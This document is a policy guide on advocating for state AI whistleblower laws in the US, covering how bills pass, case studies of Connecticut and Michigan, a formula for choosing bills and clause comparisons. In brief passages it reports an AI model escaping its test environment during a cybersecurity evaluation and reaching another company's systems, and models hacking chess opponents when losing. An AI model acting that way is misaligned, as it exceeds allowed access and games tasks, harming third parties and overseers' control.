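# Advocating for State AI Whistleblower Laws in the United States

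## What state AI whistleblower bills do and how they become law

State AI whistleblower laws bar companies that build advanced AI systems from punishing workers who report dangers or legal violations. Between 2024 and 2026, legislators in at least eight US states proposed such protections, and by December 2026 California, Connecticut and Illinois had enacted them. Most of the bills apply to frontier developers, companies that train an AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Few companies exceed that threshold. In *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (January 2026), the Institute for Law & AI could identify only OpenAI and xAI from public information.

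### Dangers that break no law

People who work on an AI model learn things about it that outsiders cannot see, such as a worrying test result or a decision to release it over someone's objection. Much of what might alarm them is legal. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation, exploited an unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. They argue that if an employee had foreseen this and warned an official, it is unclear whether the law would have protected that employee from dismissal, because protections for private-sector workers mostly cover specific kinds of wrongdoing and such a warning would not describe any of them.

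Contracts can also keep employees silent. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreement barred departing staff for life from criticising the company or admitting that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign, with nearly $2 million at risk.

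OpenAI retreated within days. It wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, and it promised to release them from non-disparagement terms unless those were mutual, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. A spokesperson said the company had never taken anyone's vested equity. That may well be true, but such a threat can deter people without being carried out. Sayidali and colleagues cite a finding by the Government Accountability Office, the research arm of Congress, that sweeping confidentiality agreements deter reports even when no court would enforce them, because employees do not know they are unenforceable. Sayidali and colleagues credit press coverage for OpenAI's retreat and think the law gave Kokotajlo little help.

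On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and six withheld their names. They wrote that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be failing to act on them. They considered ordinary whistleblower protection insufficient because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks they feared were "not yet regulated". They asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms for risk-related concerns and to open an anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked for a culture of open criticism and a promise not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed.

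All of that was a request to companies, which could ignore it. State bills turn some of it into legal duty.

The evidence behind the request is real but narrow, consisting largely of contract terms and the testimony of people who did speak. Nobody knows how many others kept quiet, or how many of them would have spoken if a statute had protected them. Eighteen months later, a coalition of whistleblower groups still cited the Right to Warn signatories to show what insiders face, in a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025) that opposed federal limits on state AI laws.

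### What general law already covers

No single federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general, and the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act was still pending in November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). An AI worker's protection therefore depends a good deal on state law.

California's general whistleblower rule, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, applies to every industry. Under the text that Counsel Stack's *Cal. Labor Code* reproduces, an employer may not stop an employee from giving information to a government agency, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a violation of a statute or regulation. The Institute for Law & AI points to two limits. The section does not cover contractors,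 whom AI companies often use to test models for dangerous behaviour. It also protects only reports of violations, so a report of a serious danger to the public is not protected unless the danger also involves a violation.

The state's official workplace notice, which Cal State San Bernardino posts, adds unsafe working conditions to the list, but only as they relate to employee safety or health. That ground would cover a toxic leak in the laboratory, but not a model that could help a stranger make a toxin.

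New York's equivalent, section 740 of its Labor Law, is broader on both counts. It covers independent contractors, and it protects people who report what they reasonably believe to be a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger breaks no law. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a risk of significant harm to one person can be enough. Sayidali and colleagues treat New York as the exception among the states, most of which protect only reports of legal violations.

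An early version of New York's frontier AI statute, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act), protected whistleblowers, but the version the governor signed did not. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the removal a missed opportunity. The loss mattered less than it would have in California because section 740 still applied. In September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal conduct through a confidential portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. However, section 740 does not require AI companies to set up an anonymous internal reporting line, which several of the AI bills do.

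A state AI safety law can also expand whistleblower protection without mentioning whistleblowers. Once a state imposes a safety duty on AI companies, any employee may report a breach of that duty under the general whistleblower statute. The Institute for Law & AI applies this reasoning to SB 53, the frontier AI law that California enacted in 2025. SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so an employee who reports such a statement to the attorney general now has the ordinary protection of section 1102.5.

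### The four parts of a whistleblower provision

Lawyers who assess these provisions commonly divide them into personal scope, material scope, channels and remedies.

A bill's personal scope determines whom it protects. Suppose a company hires an outside specialist for three months to try to get weapons instructions out of a model. If the law protects only employees, the company could end her contract on the day she reports what she found. Negotiations often narrow this scope. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 reduced the group of people who qualify.

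A law's material scope determines what whistleblowers may report. For example, an engineer might see test results suggesting that a model could help a user spread a disease, and the company might decide to release it anyway. If no statute forbids the release, a law that covers only legal violations would not protect the engineer for reporting it, but one that also covers dangers to the public would.

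Channels are the people or offices that can receive a protected report. The bills usually protect an employee who writes to the attorney general but not one who sends the same document to a newspaper. Some also require the company to set up its own channel, typically an anonymous one.

If the company retaliates anyway, a court might order remedies such as rehiring a dismissed researcher and paying the lost wages. A private right of action lets the injured worker sue without waiting for a public official to act. This can matter more than any fine. The Institute for Law & AI observes that California's labour commissioner can impose at most $10,000 per violation, a trivial sum for a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The burden of proof also affects whether a worker can win. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026,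 within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company denied any connection, and outsiders have almost no way to tell whether there was one. A law can require the employer, which has the records, to prove it had an innocent reason for the dismissal once the worker has shown some link to the objection.

The parts depend on each other. Generous remedies do nothing for a contractor whom the personal scope leaves out.

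### The path of a bill

Every state except Nebraska has two legislative chambers, and a bill must pass both in identical form before it reaches the governor. The order of the steps varies slightly by state.

**Introduction.** A legislator, called the sponsor, files the bill, and the chamber assigns it to a committee. Outsiders have the most freedom to shape the wording before filing, when nobody has yet taken a public position on it. Utah Representative Doug Fiefia drew on AI experts and child-safety groups to write HB 286, according to Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*.

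**Committee.** A small group of legislators hears testimony, votes on amendments and decides whether the bill goes further. Votes can be close enough that persuading one member changes the text. The Colorado General Assembly's *Public Safety Protections Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows that HB25-1212, which dealt only with AI whistleblowers, entered the House on 11 February 2025 and that the Judiciary Committee voted on it on 4 March. The committee adopted one amendment by 5 votes to 4 and another without objection, then sent the bill to the full House by 7 to 3. A bill approved by one committee may still be sent to others. Michigan's HB 4668 cleared the House Judiciary Committee without amendment on 10 September 2025, but the House sent it to a second committee the next day and to a third a week later, according to MichiganVotes' *2025 House Bill 4668* (2025).

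Legislative staff estimate what the bill would cost the state. Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note H.B. 286* (2026) put the net cost at $208,000 a year plus a one-time $54,800, and noted that penalties could bring in up to $1 million for a company's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. In Colorado, staff finished their first estimate ten days after the bill was introduced. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 25-1212* (2025) assumed that agencies would request any extra money through the annual budget. Sums like Utah's are small for a state, but they give reluctant legislators a respectable reason to oppose the bill. Advocates can challenge the estimate's assumptions, and a sponsor can lower the estimate by dropping a duty the bill gives to an agency.

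**On the floor**, the whole chamber debates the bill and votes on it, if it comes up. Colorado's bill never came up, because the House postponed debate in March and again in April, then on 5 May put it off until 9 May, two days after the session ended. The bill's official status is "Lost", with no floor vote on record. Utah's HB 286 also stalled. Better Utah Institute, which tracks bills, shows it at the House floor stage on 5 February 2026 and back in the Rules Committee on 3 March, and BillTrack50 (2026) lists it among the bills not passed on 6 March. Outsiders need to reach the leaders who set the calendar as well as the members who would vote.

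**Second chamber.** The bill goes through committee and a floor vote again, and any change sends it back to the first chamber for agreement. Amendments at this stage can be substantial, and advocates who stop reading after the first chamber's vote may miss these changes. CSIS reports that legislators added a duty to hire third-party evaluators to SB 53 in July 2025, after the California Senate had passed the bill, and removed it before the final version.

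**Governor.** The governor can sign or veto a bill, and in most states it becomes law if the governor does neither. The decision can take days or months. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois legislature sent SB 315 to Governor JB Pritzker on 26 June 2026, and he signed it ten days later. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until December. New York governors use this time to negotiate a chapter amendment, a follow-up law that makes agreed changes to the act. Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists the one for RAISE as enacted. While the governor decides, supporters and opponents write to the governor's office, and the affected companies are often better connected.

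### Who takes part

The sponsors come from both parties. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, is a Democrat, while Fiefia in Utah and Sarah Lightner, who introduced Michigan's bill, are Republicans. Bloomberg Government's *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* (2025) reported bipartisan support for Lightner's bill. Governors' positions do not reliably follow party either. An official told TSS Colorado, for *Artificial intelligence workers may get special protections in Colorado*, that Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, feared the state's bill would push companies to move AI development elsewhere. Business groups there accepted the general idea of protecting whistleblowers but objected to several of the bill's terms and to Colorado acting alone.

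AI safety groups tend to supply the drafting and the technical argument, and whistleblower organisations know how such laws work in other industries. Child-safety and parents' groups join when a bill also deals with children's use of AI. The parent-teacher association Utah PTA, in *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), followed HB 286 for that reason. Unions have an interest because whistleblower clauses are employment law. Connecticut put its clause in the same statute as a requirement that employers tell the state's Labor Department when AI causes a mass layoff, which Bloomberg Government's *Connecticut’s Lamont Signs AI Law With Employer Notice Mandate* describes.

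Trade associations usually oppose these bills or seek amendments. AI companies are harder to classify. OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 315 after opposing earlier bills of this type, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the startup advocacy group Engine. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Anthropic also supported SB 315.

### The main bills and their outcomes

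Only one of the eight bills in the table dealt solely with whistleblowers; the others included the protection in a larger package. Reports give two signing dates for Connecticut's SB 5 because Governor Ned Lamont signed it on 27 May 2026 (Morrison Foerster, 2026) and his office announced the signing on 29 May. Its whistleblower provisions take effect on 1 October 2026, according to the law firm Freshfields. The signing date for Illinois comes from Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Michigan's bill has not formally failed, but the last action in LegiList's *HB 4668* (2025) dates from March, and the two-year session closes at the end of December 2026. Massachusetts also had a bill, S 2630, which reproduces California's text; CSIS placed it at an early stage in June 2026.

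| Bill | Year | Form | Outcome as of December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | 2024 | Package | Governor vetoed it, September 2024 | CSIS |
| California SB 53 | 2025 | Package | Governor signed it, September 2025 | Institute for Law & AI |
| New York RAISE Act | 2025 | Package | Governor signed it, December 2025, without the whistleblower part | CSIS |
| Colorado HB25-1212 | 2025 | Stand-alone | Died on the House floor, May 2025 | Colorado General Assembly |
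| Michigan HB 4668 | 2025 | Package | In House committee; last recorded action 19 March 2026 | LegiList |
| Utah HB 286 | 2026 | Package | Died in the House, 6 March 2026 | BillTrack50 |
| Connecticut SB 5 | 2026 | Package | Governor signed it, 27 May 2026; whistleblower part in force since 1 October | Morrison Foerster |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2026 | Package | Governor signed it, 6 July 2026; whistleblower part starts 1 January 2027 | Dougherty |

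## Choosing which bills to work on

Legislators file far more AI bills than any advocacy group can follow. *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026), a June overview by the law firm Goodwin, put the number under consideration in 2026 at more than 1,500. Bills aimed at private companies rose from 86 in 2023 to 589 in 2025, according to National Conference of State Legislatures counts cited in Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*. Few bills pass, and Goodwin cites a Stanford count of 150 AI-related laws that states enacted in 2025. Even if all of those laws had come from the 589 bills, about three-quarters of the bills would not have passed that year.

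### From 1,500 bills to thirteen

Most of these bills do not concern frontier developers. IAPP's *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) listed 55 active bills on 3 March 2026, counting a House bill and its Senate companion as one. Thirteen of them, from ten states, included provisions on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that frontier developers train. One person can read those thirteen in a week or two.

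IAPP's list can miss whistleblower bills, though. It sorts bills by twelve kinds of duty, such as risk assessment and third-party review, but has no category for whistleblower protection. It also leaves out bills that apply to a single sector or only to employment, so a stand-alone whistleblower bill like Colorado's HB25-1212 might never appear. Law firms such as Steptoe and lobbying firms such as MultiState publish their own lists. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* points to a running tracker of chatbot bills, which helps in finding bills that combine child safety and frontier rules.

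Bill titles are also a poor guide. Connecticut's AI whistleblower protections came from SB 5, whose official title is *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). Supporters renamed it the Connecticut Artificial Intelligence Responsibility and Transparency Act only on the day of the final House vote (CT Mirror, 2026). It is safer to search the full text of bills on each legislature's website for terms that drafters can hardly avoid, such as "frontier developer", "catastrophic risk" and "retaliate".

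### Eight tests

Thirteen bills are still too many for a small group to work on. The tests below are ordered roughly from least to most effort. An advocate can apply the early ones at a desk, while the later ones require phone calls and some knowledge of the state.

1. Does the text add to the law the state already has? Protection for people who report a danger that breaks no law adds a lot in California and little in New York. An anonymous reporting line inside the company adds something in both.

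2. Do the companies it covers have workers in the state? A state employment law mainly protects people who work in that state, so outside California a bill may protect a branch office, a few remote staff or, for now, nobody.

3. Who sponsors it, and which committee has it? A committee chair from the majority party can schedule a hearing on his or her own bill. A member of the minority may have filed one mainly to make a point. The sponsor's staff will often tell a caller which it is.

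4. How much of the session is left? The number of committees still ahead matters as much as the number of weeks. SB 5 needed the approval of three, and got the last two in a single week in April.

5. What has the governor done on the subject? A veto threat can kill a bill long before it reaches the governor, because legislative leaders are reluctant to spend floor time on a bill they expect to lose. Bills that the governor has requested are better evidence than speeches.

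6. Who will oppose it, and which part do they object to? Opponents of a large package often care about one part of it and will let the others through.

7. Would other states copy it? Massachusetts's bill copies California's, and Botero and Zweifel-Keegan report that New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on condition that legislators amend it to be nearly identical to California's law. States copy weak wording as readily as strong wording.

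8. What would one more group change? If a dozen organisations already back a bill, another signature is worth very little. A lawyer who has litigated whistleblower cases, or a former lab employee who is willing to meet legislators, could be worth a good deal.

Advocates can immediately drop a bill that adds nothing to existing law and that no other state would copy. The other answers mostly raise or lower a bill's odds, so comparing bills takes some arithmetic.

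### A formula for comparing bills

A simple formula is enough:

gain per week = (chance of enactment with the group's work − chance without it) × value of the provision ÷ staff weeks

The group sets the value itself, say on a scale from 0 to 10. Every number in the worked example that follows is invented.

Suppose a strong stand-alone whistleblower bill has a 10% chance of becoming law, and the group could raise that to 15% with six weeks of work. If the group rates the bill at 8, the expected gain is 0.05 × 8 = 0.4, or about 0.07 per week of work.

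Now suppose a weaker whistleblower section, which the group rates at 5, is part of a large package. The package has a 75% chance of passing whatever the group does, but the section has a 40% chance of surviving negotiations, so the section's chance of becoming law is 0.75 × 0.40 = 30%. Five weeks of work would raise its chance of surviving to 60% and its chance of becoming law to 45%. The gain is 0.15 × 5 = 0.75, or 0.15 a week, more than twice the return on the stronger bill.

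The ranking is fragile, as the table shows.

| Invented case | Chance without → with the group | Value | Weeks | Gain | Gain per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone bill | 10% → 15% | 8 | 6 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Package section | 30% → 45% | 5 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Package section after amendments weaken it | 30% → 45% | 2 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Package section that other groups already defend | 30% → 35% | 5 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
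| Stand-alone bill, and the group knows the committee chair | 10% → 25% | 8 | 6 | 1.20 | 0.20 |

With the other numbers unchanged, the stand-alone bill ranks above the package section once the group's work adds a little over 11 percentage points to that bill's chances, instead of 5. Nobody can estimate a bill's chances that precisely, but the formula is still useful for finding out what colleagues disagree about. Two people who rank the bills differently may agree entirely on the politics but disagree about how much a weak provision is worth, which is much easier to discuss.

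The first column also helps advocates avoid the common mistake of preferring bills that look likely to pass. A high chance of passing is not a reason to work on a bill that would pass without their help.

A group can also gain by improving a provision that is likely to pass without its help. Counting this, the gain from its work is (chance with × value with) − (chance without × value without). If a section has an 80% chance of passing either way, and four weeks of work on its wording would raise its value from 5 to 6, the gain is 0.8 × 6 − 0.8 × 5 = 0.8, or 0.2 a week. That equals the best case in the table, but a group that considered only bills that needed help to pass would overlook it.

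A bill's value should include the chance that other states will copy its text. It should be lower if a weak provision would let legislators consider the matter settled and refuse to reopen it.

### Connecticut's SB 5

At the start of 2026, an AI bill looked unlikely to pass in Connecticut. AI Law Wiki's *Connecticut SB 5 AI Regulation 2026* (2026), which is not an authoritative source, lists a comprehensive bill that failed in 2024 and a narrower one that failed in 2025. The 2025 bill, SB 2, passed the Senate after a last-minute deal. Governor Ned Lamont, who had long worried that regulation would drive away business, then threatened a veto, and the House declined to vote on the bill.

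Senator James Maroney, the lead author of SB 5, co-chaired the General Law Committee, which introduced the bill. His position got the bill a hearing but could not secure Governor Lamont's support. CT Mirror reports that in the first days of the session Maroney appeared at a press conference with Attorney General William Tong, who quickly backed many of the bill's ideas. Lamont had requested his own bills on children's use of social media and chatbots and on a "regulatory sandbox", which lets companies test products under looser rules. Legislators folded parts of these into SB 5. CT Mirror took this as a sign that Lamont was willing to let his own proposals pass or fail with Maroney's, and the House agreed to take up the bill. The Senate passed it 32 to 4 on 21 April, and the House passed it 131 to 17 on 1 May.

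The bill had also changed from a single framework for high-risk AI (SB 2) to a set of narrower rules in 39 sections (SB 5), according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The whistleblower section takes its definitions from the California and New York frontier laws but omits their other duties, so developers need not publish safety plans or report incidents to the state. It protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's conduct poses a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel by 1 January 2027 and update their directors every quarter on the reports it receives.

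The Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026), which summarises testimony from the 4 March hearing, shows modest and scattered support for the bill's whistleblower protections. Representative Nick Menapace called them essential to public safety. Rock Vitale, who runs a company that helps businesses adopt AI, argued that news about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed the need for them. AFT Connecticut, a teachers' union, endorsed them among other things, as did a student from an AI ethics society at Brown University. Connecticut Voices for Children, an advocacy group, praised them but considered the bar for catastrophic risk extremely high. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), the enacted text, sets that bar at harm to more than fifty people or a billion dollars in damage from a single incident. The *Joint Favorable Report* lists no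 whistleblower organisation.

The whistleblower section probably survived because most of the business opposition was to other parts of the bill. This is an inference from the testimony, since none of the negotiators seems to have explained it publicly. Restaurants, hospitals, staffing agencies and private colleges all objected to the sections on AI in hiring and other employment decisions, which would affect almost any employer. The whistleblower section applied to a handful of companies, none of them an obvious Connecticut employer. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, did object to the definition of "frontier developer", and a consortium of colleges and companies asked the committee to make sure it did not cover university researchers.

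The state's main business lobby, the Connecticut Business and Industry Association (CBIA), paid the section more attention than the hearing report suggests. CBIA told its members in *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* (2026) that it had opposed a separate AI regime because Connecticut already protected employees who raise public safety concerns. It also took credit for confining the section to frontier developers, capping the penalties, excluding private lawsuits and leaving enforcement to the attorney general. It seems to claim too much credit for some of this, because the official summary of the bill's purpose already refers to frontier developers and the section's limits follow the pattern of other states' frontier laws. Still, CBIA was present when legislators decided that researchers could not sue under this section if their employers retaliated.

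On the eight tests, SB 5 scores well for its sponsor and, by March, for the governor's attitude, but badly for the number of workers it covers. How much it adds to existing law is debatable. CBIA's complaint about duplication may be partly right, though even CBIA does not suggest that Connecticut already required anonymous reporting lines. The bill is probably more valuable as a model for other states than it is locally, because it shows that a state can pass whistleblower protection without the rest of a frontier law. A specialist group might have done little to help it pass, but might have improved its wording a fair amount by pressing for the right to sue while a business lobby pressed against it. Several unions did ask for a private right of action, but mainly for workers harmed by automated decisions. *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (Office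 of Governor Ned Lamont, 2026) does not mention whistleblowers, which suggests that the governor gave up nothing by accepting the section.

### Michigan's HB 4668

HB 4668 began with advantages that most bills lack. Its sponsor, Sarah Lightner, is a Republican in a chamber with a Republican speaker, and she chaired the Judiciary Committee, where the bill started. She introduced it on 24 June 2025, and by 26 June Gander Newsroom (2025) had reported testimony from its first hearing.

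The bill went well beyond whistleblowers. *What Guardrails Are Needed For AI*, from the Michigan legislative news service MIRS, reports that developers spending more than $100 million a year on foundation models or $5 million on one model would have to publish and follow safety protocols, report on them every quarter and hire an outside auditor. The attorney general could seek fines of up to $1 million. Two witnesses from AI safety groups, Andrew Doris of Secure AI Project and Daniel Kroth of the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, spoke in support of the bill. Kroth told the committee about AI models that hack their opponent when they are losing at chess.

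Members asked who would be liable if a system reprogrammed itself to commit a crime, who would police the companies, and whether the bill would conflict with federal policy. Representative Kelly Breen, a Democrat, spent some of her time on Lightner's companion bill, HB 4667, which would have created an eight-year felony for using AI to commit any crime. None of the questions MIRS reported was about the whistleblower provision.

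According to the Michigan House of Representatives' *Journal of the House of Representatives* (2025), the committee then voted 10 to 0 to recommend that the House refer HB 4668 to the Committee on Communications and Technology. It did not recommend that the bill pass, although at the same meeting it reported a mental health bill "with the recommendation that the bill then pass". Bill trackers gave a more favorable impression. MichiganVotes recorded HB 4668 as "Reported without amendment" on 10 September, and LegiPlex's *Michigan 2025-2026 Regular Session All Bills* has "Report Pass" for 11 September. A unanimous vote to refer a bill is much weaker evidence of support than a unanimous vote to pass it, so an advocate who relied on the trackers would have overrated the bill's chances.

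A week later the bill moved again, apparently for reasons unrelated to AI policy. The new committee's chair, Jaime Greene, had missed session days to travel to Israel. MIRS's *Greene's Committee Stripped Of Bills For Taking Israel Trip* (2025) reported that on 18 September House leaders took all thirteen bills from the committee and spread them among other committees. A Republican source told MIRS that Speaker Matt Hall had warned members not to travel while the budget was unfinished. The Speaker's office had not commented when MIRS published. HB 4668 went to the Committee on Regulatory Reform. The Michigan House of Representatives journal for that day shows each bill passing briefly through second reading, when the whole House can debate a bill, on its way to the next committee, so a tracker might easily log this move as progress too.

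On 19 March 2026 the House sent HB 4668 back to the Communications and Technology Committee. LegiPlex's *Michigan House Bill HB4538* shows that the House did the same that day with another of the thirteen, a bill about landlords and tenants, so the move probably had more to do with the Speaker and Greene making peace than with any new interest in AI safety. The record for HB 4668 shows no later action. *Committee Hears Testimony on AI Legislation* (Gullett, 2026) reports that in May the committee instead heard Greene's own AI bill, HB 5899, which would create a board to oversee state agencies' use of AI. With only weeks of the session left, HB 4668 will almost certainly not pass.

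Greene's trip explains at most the lost winter, and there were earlier signs of trouble. A Bloomberg Government headline mentioned gridlock in July 2025. *AI bills in Michigan House follow heavy-handed and punitive regulatory approach*, published by the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in the state, predicted that Lightner's two bills would drive AI development out of Michigan, probably to Asia. Lightner's committee was also only the first of two, and she had no authority beyond it. A group that had spent the summer of 2025 helping her would have needed to spend the autumn on Greene, then on a third chair and the Speaker's office, without any sign that those people cared about the bill. This makes staff time easy to underestimate, and a planned six weeks can turn into twenty.

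### Stand-alone bill or package

Connecticut and Michigan both used packages, with opposite results. Across all the states, governors signed four of the seven main packages, and three of those four kept the whistleblower part. The only stand-alone bill, Colorado's, failed. One failure is almost no evidence of how stand-alone bills do in general, so arguments for either form have to be based mostly on how each one works.

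Opponents of a stand-alone bill have to argue against protecting whistleblowers, which few of them like doing. Supporters can endorse the bill without reservations, and the sponsor can't give up the whistleblower protections to save another section. But legislative leaders need a reason to make time for the bill on the calendar. If the protections are part of a package, they can advance because leaders care about its other provisions. SB 5, which included a whistleblower section, got its floor vote because the governor wanted the bill's rules on children's social media.

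A whistleblower provision in a broader AI bill can fail because of disputes over the rest of the bill. Connecticut's 2025 bill failed because of general concerns about innovation. Negotiators may also drop the whistleblower provision to save a larger section, and New York's RAISE Act lost its provision before the governor signed it.

A group working on a package can write that it supports one section and takes no position on the others. Members of the Brown student society divided SB 5 among themselves, with one testifying on education, another on subscription terms, another on hiring, and another on chatbots, frontier models and whistleblowers. Standalone bills can also become parts of packages, and parts of packages can become standalone bills. Two of the bills that Lamont requested started out separately, and parts of them ended up in SB 5. Even if a standalone whistleblower bill has little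 chance of passing, filing it gives the sponsor finished text to use when a package needs a section.

### Adding child safety

In 2026, several legislators introduced bills that combined rules on catastrophic risk with rules to protect children. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan identify Illinois's SB 3261, Nebraska's LB 1083, Tennessee's HB 1898 and Utah's HB 286. Each would require developers to publish a child protection plan, and Illinois's would also require an outside auditor to check the company's compliance with its plans. The Illinois House version, HB 4705, applied to both frontier developers and large chatbot providers, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705*.

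Chatbot bills are attractive because advocates can win votes for them without persuading legislators that AI could help someone make a bioweapon. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan counted more than 60 of these bills in 30 states early in 2026. Parents' groups have members in every district, and a legislator who thinks catastrophic risk is remote may have a teenager who uses a chatbot. In Connecticut's final House debate, members of both parties spoke of young people.

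But adding chatbot rules to a bill brings new opponents as well as new supporters. Frontier rules concern a few very large developers, some of which support them. Chatbot rules also affect every big chatbot provider, and they raise free-speech questions that whistleblower protection does not. NetChoice, a technology trade association, told the Connecticut committee that parts of SB 5 would require age checks that raise First Amendment concerns, and CBIA warned that courts had struck down similar laws on children's online safety elsewhere. A group that supports a bill for its whistleblower section can end up in a fight over age verification, a subject on which it has no expertise and perhaps no position.

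Legislators can also pass the popular child safety half of a package without the whistleblower half. Michigan's SB 760, which deals only with chatbots and children, passed the state Senate by 20 votes to 17 on 29 April 2026, according to MichiganVotes' *2025 Senate Bill 760* (2025). It then went to the House committee where HB 4668 was already pending. In Illinois, HB 4705 returned to the Rules Committee on 27 March, and the state's frontier law, enacted that summer, came from a different bill, SB 315. Utah's HB 286 died in the House. Most bills fail, so these outcomes do not prove that child safety hurt the bills, but there is little sign so far that it saves bills that would otherwise fail. In terms of the formula, adding child safety raises the chance that a package passes and may lower the chance that the whistleblower section is still in it. A group should estimate these two chances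 separately before it agrees to a combined bill.

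## Judging a bill's text and choosing what to ask for

A group should judge a bill by its wording, and the decisive words are often in the definitions. A sponsor may announce protection for "whistleblowers" when the bill's definitions limit it to a few dozen people. The quickest check is to imagine a worker with a specific concern and read through the text to see whether any clause excludes them.

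### What each clause does

"Employee" usually excludes contractors, so a drafter who wants to cover them has to name them. New York's section 740, which FindLaw reproduces, lists former employees and individuals who work as independent contractors and have no employees of their own. Michigan's HB 4668, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Transparency Act* (2025), listed corporate officers, contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks.

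The most important words in the clause on what people may report are the adjectives and numbers. New York covers a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, with no minimum number of victims. SB 53 requires the danger to come from a catastrophic risk, defined by a threshold of harm to more than fifty people or a billion dollars in damage. Connecticut later copied that threshold, and Michigan's bill required more than 100 people. An engineer who expected a model to help someone poison thirty commuters could report it in New York, but in California would need to point to a broken law.

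The standard of belief determines whether the law protects a worker who turns out to be wrong. "Good faith" requires only an honest belief, while "reasonable cause to believe" also requires grounds that would persuade a sensible person with the same information. The difference is small for a falsified test result but large for a forecast of what a new model might do, because sensible people in the same lab often disagree about such forecasts. Michigan's wording was the most lenient, protecting any report unless the employee knew it was false.

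Advocates need to check whether a bill protects reports made inside the company as well as reports made outside it. Michigan's bill required an anonymous internal process but prohibited retaliation only for reports to federal or state authorities, so that section did not protect a worker who used the internal process. The text of Utah's HB 286 that the Utah Legislature published protected reports made to one state office or through the company's formal process, but not a conversation with a manager.

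Under SB 53's burden of proof, a worker must first show that their report was probably a contributing factor in the company's action against them. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have taken the same action anyway. A company whose only other ground was one mediocre performance review would probably lose under this rule but might win under an ordinary one.

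Remedies compensate the worker, while penalties often go to the state, and a bill may contain one without the other. Bills also set different deadlines for suing. Michigan's bill gave workers 90 days, which can expire while they are still negotiating severance, and New York gives them two years.

Most of the texts require employers to tell workers about their rights, by a poster or a yearly letter, though Utah's did not. If a bill requires an anonymous internal channel, it helps to check how often the company must reply and whether an accused executive would see the report. SB 53 requires monthly updates to the person who reported and keeps the report from any director or officer accused in it. The strongest clause on confidentiality agreements is in the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Public Safety Protection from the Risks of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), the original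 text of HB25-1212. It voided any contract that limited disclosure of safety risks and treated an attempt to impose one as a violation in itself.

None of the AI texts compared below mentions a worker's own shares, although OpenAI's exit agreement threatened them. Connecticut's, Illinois's and Utah's texts use the word "equity", but only to exclude a fall in share prices from the billion-dollar threshold.

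### Seven texts side by side

The first table covers dangers that break no law, the topic on which the texts differ most. The Colorado rows include the changes in the Colorado General Assembly's *House Committee of Reference Report* (2025), and the Illinois rows include the state's general Whistleblower Act, which SB 315 amended.

| Law or bill | Who may report a legal danger | How serious it must be | Belief | Recipients outside the company |
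|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Covered employees | More than 50 people or over $1 billion | Reasonable cause | Attorney general, federal authorities |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Covered employees | As California, but without models that evade control | Reasonable cause | No list |
| Illinois SB 315 and general act | Any employee | Any substantial and specific danger | Good faith | Any government or law enforcement agency |
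| New York section 740 | Employees, former employees, individual contractors | Any substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Reasonable belief | Any public body, usually after telling the employer |
| Colorado HB25-1212 (failed) | Employees, contractors, officers | Substantial risk of death, injury or property damage | Reasonable cause | Attorney general, other appropriate authorities |
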